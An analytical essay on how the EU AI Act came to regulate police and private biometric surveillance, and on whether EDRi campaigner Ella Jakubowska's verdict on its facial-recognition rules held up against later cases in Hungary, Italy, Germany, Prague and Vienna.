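The last round of talks opened at 3 p.m. on 6 December 2023. Negotiators spent most of the first 22 hours on the large models behind chatbots, then adjourned with the police exceptions unresolved. Eunews (2023) reported that the Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost whole. During the talks, the Council proposed letting the police sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation when there was a direct link to a specific crime or threat. For retrospective identification, the police would only have had to notify regulators, with no judge involved. Henning published the text of the proposal in *The Member States' Wish List*. Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, and Benifei opposed them.

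The two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December.

| Use of biometrics | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Full ban | Ban with somewhat narrower exceptions |
| Live identification by companies | No ban | Full ban | No ban |
| Retrospective identification by police | No ban | Ban unless a judge authorises it in a serious case | Only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes |
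| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Ban for employers and schools |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | No ban | Ban | Ban for some traits, such as race and religion |

The news service Agence Europe headlined its account of the second day "Victory for the EU Council on security issues". That is right about live facial recognition, although the Parliament won some limits. The list of crimes that could justify a search for a suspect shrank from 32 types in the Commission's draft to 19 in the Council's December proposal, and Maggiore and colleagues count 16 in the final Act. The Parliament got very little on national security, and a source on its side told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

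In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), Jakubowska said it was "hard to be excited" about a law that had taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the EU for the first time. She credited the Parliament with fighting to limit the damage and called the biometric rules "at best lukewarm". EDRi especially criticised the rule on emotion recognition, which left out the police and border authorities, where the network thought the harm was greatest.

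Unlike Jakubowska, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, welcomed the absence of a "sweeping, categorical ban" on biometric identification, calling it "a step in the right direction", according to ASIS International's *EU Reaches Deal for Comprehensive AI Rules* (2023). It also welcomed the decision to restrict categorisation only in specific cases.

### The change after the deal

The December deal was a political agreement, and officials still had to write the legal text. Spain, which chaired the Council's side, promised that nothing of substance would change after 8 December. The Reclaim Your Face coalition had seen one clear gain in the deal, a limit on retrospective identification, but this was much weaker in the full draft that the Council had by 22 December. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the coalition blamed pressure from the member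 states, reportedly led by France, and said that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now be enough to justify retrospective identification.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had worked on the law for her group, called the result an "attack on civil rights". She said in Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker* that the new wording let the police use retrospective facial recognition without a court's approval. Galaxus' *EU draft law promoting facial recognition* reports two more of her objections, taken from the German news site Netzpolitik. Negotiators had dropped the list of offences, so the police could use the technology to pursue minor ones. They also hadn't said how old footage must be to count as recorded, and Hahn thought a delay of a few minutes might be enough to escape the rules on live use.

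Jakubowska's example was abortion in Poland. Polish law punishes people who help with an illegal abortion, not the woman who has one, but the example still shows that without a common list of crimes, the permitted uses of facial recognition depend on each country's criminal code.

The police did not need authorisation to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led to Mr H fits this exception. Jakubowska and Naranjo would have allowed such a search, but only for a serious crime and with independent approval. Even people who favour police use of the technology could want both conditions, so Hahn's objection is hard to dismiss as absolutism.

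The member states approved the text in February 2024. The Commission reminded them at the time that they could adopt stricter national rules on facial recognition, emotion recognition and categorisation, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

### How much influence did the campaign have?

After the June 2023 vote, Jakubowska wrote that the Parliament had "listened closely to all of our demands". Some direct evidence supports this. When the Commission's draft leaked in April 2021, about 60 MEPs asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance as EDRi and Reclaim Your Face defined it. Two years later the Parliament adopted much of what the November 2021 statement had asked for, including extending the ban to private companies and banning categorisation and some emotion recognition.

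But others were asking for the same things. The data protection authorities had called for a general ban in June 2021, and a legislator who wanted one could cite them without having heard of the campaign. The idea also predated Reclaim Your Face, since the Commission had reportedly dropped a temporary ban from its White Paper before the campaign began. It is more plausible that the campaign sustained attention to the issue than that it put the issue on the agenda.

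The campaign's claims about public support also call for caution. In June 2023 Jakubowska wrote that it had a quarter of a million supporters, three times the number who had signed the citizens' initiative, but earlier that year Reclaim Your Face had put the figure at close to 100,000.

Campaigners get clearer credit for another part of the Act, the duty to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, which is critical of the law, attributes this duty to pressure from civil society. AlgorithmWatch made a similar claim in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. The fund wrote that "much was achieved" through the advocacy of hundreds of organisations, but it finances many of them.

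A comparison of the Act's biometric rules with the Commission's draft of April 2021 is better evidence of the campaign's influence than anyone's testimony. The draft did not include the bans on building facial databases from scraped images, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, or on some categorisation, but the Parliament's text did. If the campaign changed the law, it probably did so through these bans. The campaign cared most about live identification by the police, where the governments got a result much closer to the Commission's draft than to the Parliament's text.

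Campaigners could see how MEPs voted and lobby them accordingly, but the governments' ambassadors met behind closed doors. In January 2025, more than a year after the deal, Maggiore and colleagues published their account of which governments had asked for what.

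## What does the final Act allow, and has her verdict held up?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Jakubowska had already given her verdict at the start of May 2024. In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), she called the bans "full of holes" and described the law as a step towards legalising live facial recognition. Later that month she wrote EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide to the clauses that activists could still use.

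She also saw two reasons for hope. The EU had accepted that a democratic society must ban some uses of AI, which could set a precedent for other countries, and member states could still pass stricter laws.

### The final rules

| Use of biometrics | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | All use, unless a national law permits an exception | Searches for victims and missing people, for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, and to prevent grave threats |
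| Retrospective identification by police | Untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person | Searches linked to an offence, in most cases with authorisation |
| Identification by companies | Nothing | Whatever the GDPR permits |
| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education | Medical and safety uses there, and most uses elsewhere |
| Categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by gender, health or disability, and some police sorting of images |
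| Face databases | Building them by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage | Collecting images in a targeted way |

As in the Commission's draft, each exception for live use applies only where a national law adopts it. The exception for suspects also covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*. Before starting, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

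The police may use the system only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Jakubowska's guide, following the law professor Douwe Korff, takes this to mean that the police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out fishing expeditions. But the third exception also covers the "identification" of a suspect, so a court might well allow the police to search for someone they have an image of but can't name.

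Her guide describes the ban as covering the entire EU, which is not quite right. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that most of the bans are based on the EU treaties' single market provisions, but the police rules on biometrics are based on the data protection article. Denmark has an opt-out from police rules based on that article, and Ireland has a partial one.

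For recorded footage, Article 26(10) requires the police to get authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, and keeps the exemption for first identifications. The guide says that retrospective use is effectively banned until each country updates its laws. That looks like a mistake, because Article 26(10) puts duties on the police directly and, unlike the rule on live use, does not require an authorising law. The Law Enforcement Directive does require a legal basis, but that requirement predates the AI Act.

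The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, which the law firm Freshfields summarised in a four-part series. They are not binding, but they partly address Svenja Hahn's worry that police could escape the rules on live use by waiting a few minutes. In the Commission's view, a delay generally counts as significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. Police can still use photographs to identify someone the day after they leave an evening march, under the looser rules for delayed use.

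### Emotions, borders and national security

The ban on emotion recognition also protects job applicants, according to the Commission's guidelines. Outside work and education, developers of emotion recognition systems must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and users must normally tell people about the systems, with an exception for the police. A successor to iBorderCtrl, the automated lie detector that EDRi condemned in 2020, could therefore be legal at an EU border. Jakubowska, who called such systems "pseudoscientific AI mind-reading", was right that the Act lets police and border guards use them.

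Borders are also outside the ban on live identification, because the Act's definition of a publicly accessible space excludes border control areas. Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* adds that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities have a "total exemption" until at least 2031. That is too broad, because the longest delay applies to AI components of the EU's large border, migration and police databases that are in use before August 2027, and even these must respect the bans.

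Article 2(3) exempts AI used for national security from the whole Act, including its bans. Jakubowska called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". CFG's *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It notes that French intelligence, German state police forces, Europol and the EU's border agency Frontex all have software from the American company Palantir, and that the Act no longer applies when such bodies invoke national security. The exemption is a little narrower than this suggests, because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that also used the same cameras to look for burglars would lose the exemption. But outsiders will rarely be able to check what a secret system is used for.

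### Does the Act legalise live facial recognition?

Strictly speaking, the Act does not itself legalise live facial recognition by the police in public. The practice is illegal in any country that has not passed a law authorising it, and the Act made this clearer than it had been. Jakubowska's guide acknowledges this and calls the default ban "a win". Some of the coverage was less careful. In January 2025, Maggiore and colleagues wrote that governments would have the power to track people in public "in a matter of days", although it was the ban that was about to take effect.

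On 1 May 2024 she wrote that the Act "legitimises these horrifying practices", but by 27 May she had changed this to "risks legitimising" them, which is easier to defend. Before the Act, she wrote, no EU country had explicitly allowed live public facial recognition, and a government that wanted to allow it would have had to design the rules and justify them under the Law Enforcement Directive. Now it can copy three exceptions that the Parliament and 27 governments have already agreed. Whether that amounts to legalisation depends on how many governments copy them.

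### Is private use already illegal?

The guide is least consistent about companies. It says that the Act "does not ban" live identification by anyone other than the police, but then says that the Act already treats all such use as banned. A few months earlier, the Reclaim Your Face coalition had complained that the Act's limits would not apply to private companies at all.

Jakubowska bases her second claim on recital 39, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. According to the recital, data protection authorities have already issued "prohibition decisions" against remote biometric identification outside policing. She concludes that none of the GDPR's exceptions, including consent and substantial public interest, can ever apply to such identification.

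A recital cannot create a prohibition that is missing from the articles. This one reports what some authorities have decided, and it also mentions that the GDPR's ban has "limited exceptions". Denmark's scanning of football crowds, which the coalition had criticised in 2021, shows that at least one country thought an exception was available.

In practice, though, she is nearly right. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. A shop that wants to scan everyone at the door would struggle to show that they had all freely consented. So most private use is probably illegal, but each case has to be judged under the GDPR, and the campaign had wanted a new law to end that situation.

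### Clearview AI and the scraping ban

Of the Act's bans, the one on scraping comes closest to what the campaign asked for, and Jakubowska names Clearview AI as its obvious target. European regulators had already found the company's database illegal. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply. Clearview argued that EU privacy law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU.

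A new ban does little to stop a company that ignores the existing one. It is more useful against European governments and firms that might build their own face databases. The ban covers AI systems that "create or expand" such a database, but it does not clearly cover police who search one that someone else built. Existing law can cover those searches, as it did in 2021 when Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview.

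Germany may provide the first serious test. In 2026 Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt proposed new biometric powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, alongside a draft on criminal investigations, with comments due by 2 April. Mysterium VPN, a privacy software vendor, argues on its blog that the plans conflict with the scraping ban, which has no exception for the police. Whether they do depends largely on how the search would work. An officer can compare a suspect's photograph with a few public profiles without building a database, but to compare it with the whole internet in a reasonable time, the police or a contractor would need to collect and index faces beforehand, which looks like the conduct the Act forbids.

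The drafts are a setback for Jakubowska's hopes, however a court rules on them. Her guide had named Germany and Austria as the countries most likely to pass a full national ban.

### Hungary and Budapest Pride

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law so that the police could ban Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Attending was a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

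The Act's list of 16 serious crimes includes nothing of this kind, so live facial recognition at the march would have been illegal. But the Hungarian police could compare still photographs with an official database afterwards, and the Act's rules on retrospective identification did not yet apply. Such use was still subject to the Law Enforcement Directive and human rights law. The Strasbourg court's judgment in Glukhin's case is closely relevant because Russia had also used facial recognition against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. The Commission said it was examining the Hungarian law.

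The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with well over 100,000 people, and the police later said they would not pursue the participants.

Of everything that has happened since 2024, Hungary's case bears out Jakubowska's fears most directly. She had warned that governments would use biometric surveillance against minorities and protesters, and that the distinction between live and recorded images would let them do it. However, Hungary relied on a gap in the Act and a national law of its own rather than abusing the Act's exceptions.

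### Italy copies the exceptions

Italy is the better test of whether the exceptions would spread. On 24 June 2026, its government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI (Camera dei deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), submitted to a parliamentary committee that July, raised concerns about the retrospective identification of people entering public events and about an urgent procedure that the police could start orally. It also discussed removing drug trafficking from the scope of live identification.

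A Commission spokesperson then warned that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice and said that the Commission did not want AI to monitor where people went every day, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). This was simpler than the law, which has three exceptions, listed in Magenta's *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (2026). The cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August.

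Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes how live facial recognition was expected to work. Article 8 of the decree permits it to prevent a specific and serious threat, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A senior police officer applies to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long the police may use the system. In urgent cases the police can begin after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to apply, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. The police may compare faces only with a database made for that operation, which they must delete when the authorisation ends.

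The prosecutor's role is the weak point, because prosecutors are a party to criminal proceedings. Il Post notes that in other areas an impartial judge grants such permissions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to telephone data. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that prosecutors and judges would share the task under the amended decree, but did not explain how. Jakubowska's guide had advised campaigners to insist on an independent judicial authority and to get the urgent procedure deleted.

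The rules on recorded footage are stricter. Vinciguerra (2026) explains in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that police may keep video from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days, but may not process anyone's biometric data in advance. They can run facial recognition only after a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. The rules would prohibit searching a huge archive for an unknown suspect, as the French police did with Mr H, although the AI Act permits it.

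The decree became law on 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The next day, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) described it as part of a "flurry of activity" over live facial recognition in Europe.

Jakubowska had predicted both outcomes. As she feared, Italy's government has used the Act as a model for authorising live facial recognition, less than two years after the bans took effect. But as she hoped, political pressure also narrowed the decree and produced limits on the use of recorded footage that the Parliament had failed to get into the Act. On balance, the Italian case supports her fear more than her hope, because the new power applies to live cameras while the stricter rules apply to recorded footage.

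### Prague and Vienna

Two other cases are more encouraging for her. In the first, Czech police had used live facial recognition at Prague airport for several years and switched it off in August 2025, some six months after the ban began to apply. The delay reflects poorly on the authorities, but the Act helped to end a working system in a country with no law authorising it, which a statute that merely legalised the technology could not have done.

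Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped. He learned about the facial recognition only when he asked for his data. Austria's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The police had relied on a general provision written for fingerprint records, and their internal safeguards could not replace safeguards in law.

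epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint, concludes that every such search since 2020 that relied on the provision lacked a valid legal basis. That follows from the authority's reasoning, although the complaint concerned one man. The group also mentions an Austrian who spent two months in prison after software wrongly identified him as the head of a criminal organisation.

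The protester's case confirms Jakubowska's warning about recorded images and her advice that data protection law would remain useful. The ruling did not rely on the AI Act. The case also complicates her hopes for Austria, whose government had objected to the Act's exceptions for live use as "too far-reaching" while its own police were searching photographs without a proper legal basis. Because the ruling was based on the lack of a clear law, the government could respond by writing one.

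### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The existing bans stayed in place, but the duties for high-risk uses such as biometric identification moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Addicting Info's *The EU AI Act explained*. EDRi had campaigned against the package.

The delay matters most for police searches of recorded footage. It postpones Article 26(10), so the AI Act will not require the police to seek authorisation for these searches for another 16 months. Jakubowska had complained that the rules were weak, but she had not foreseen the delay and had told campaigners to expect them around the middle of 2026. Antigone, an Italian prisoners' rights group, argued that the postponement made it more important for Italy's own law to avoid further leniency.

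The same package gave some support to her other prediction, that one ban would make the next easier. It added a ban on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, effective 2 December 2026. Candelario (2026) points out in *EU AI Act: Nudify Apps Banned Dec. 2, Yet Fakes Stay Online* that the ban stops companies from offering the tools in the EU but does not remove images already online. The EU has shown that it will ban more uses when the harm is plain and few governments want the technology for themselves, but many governments want live facial recognition.
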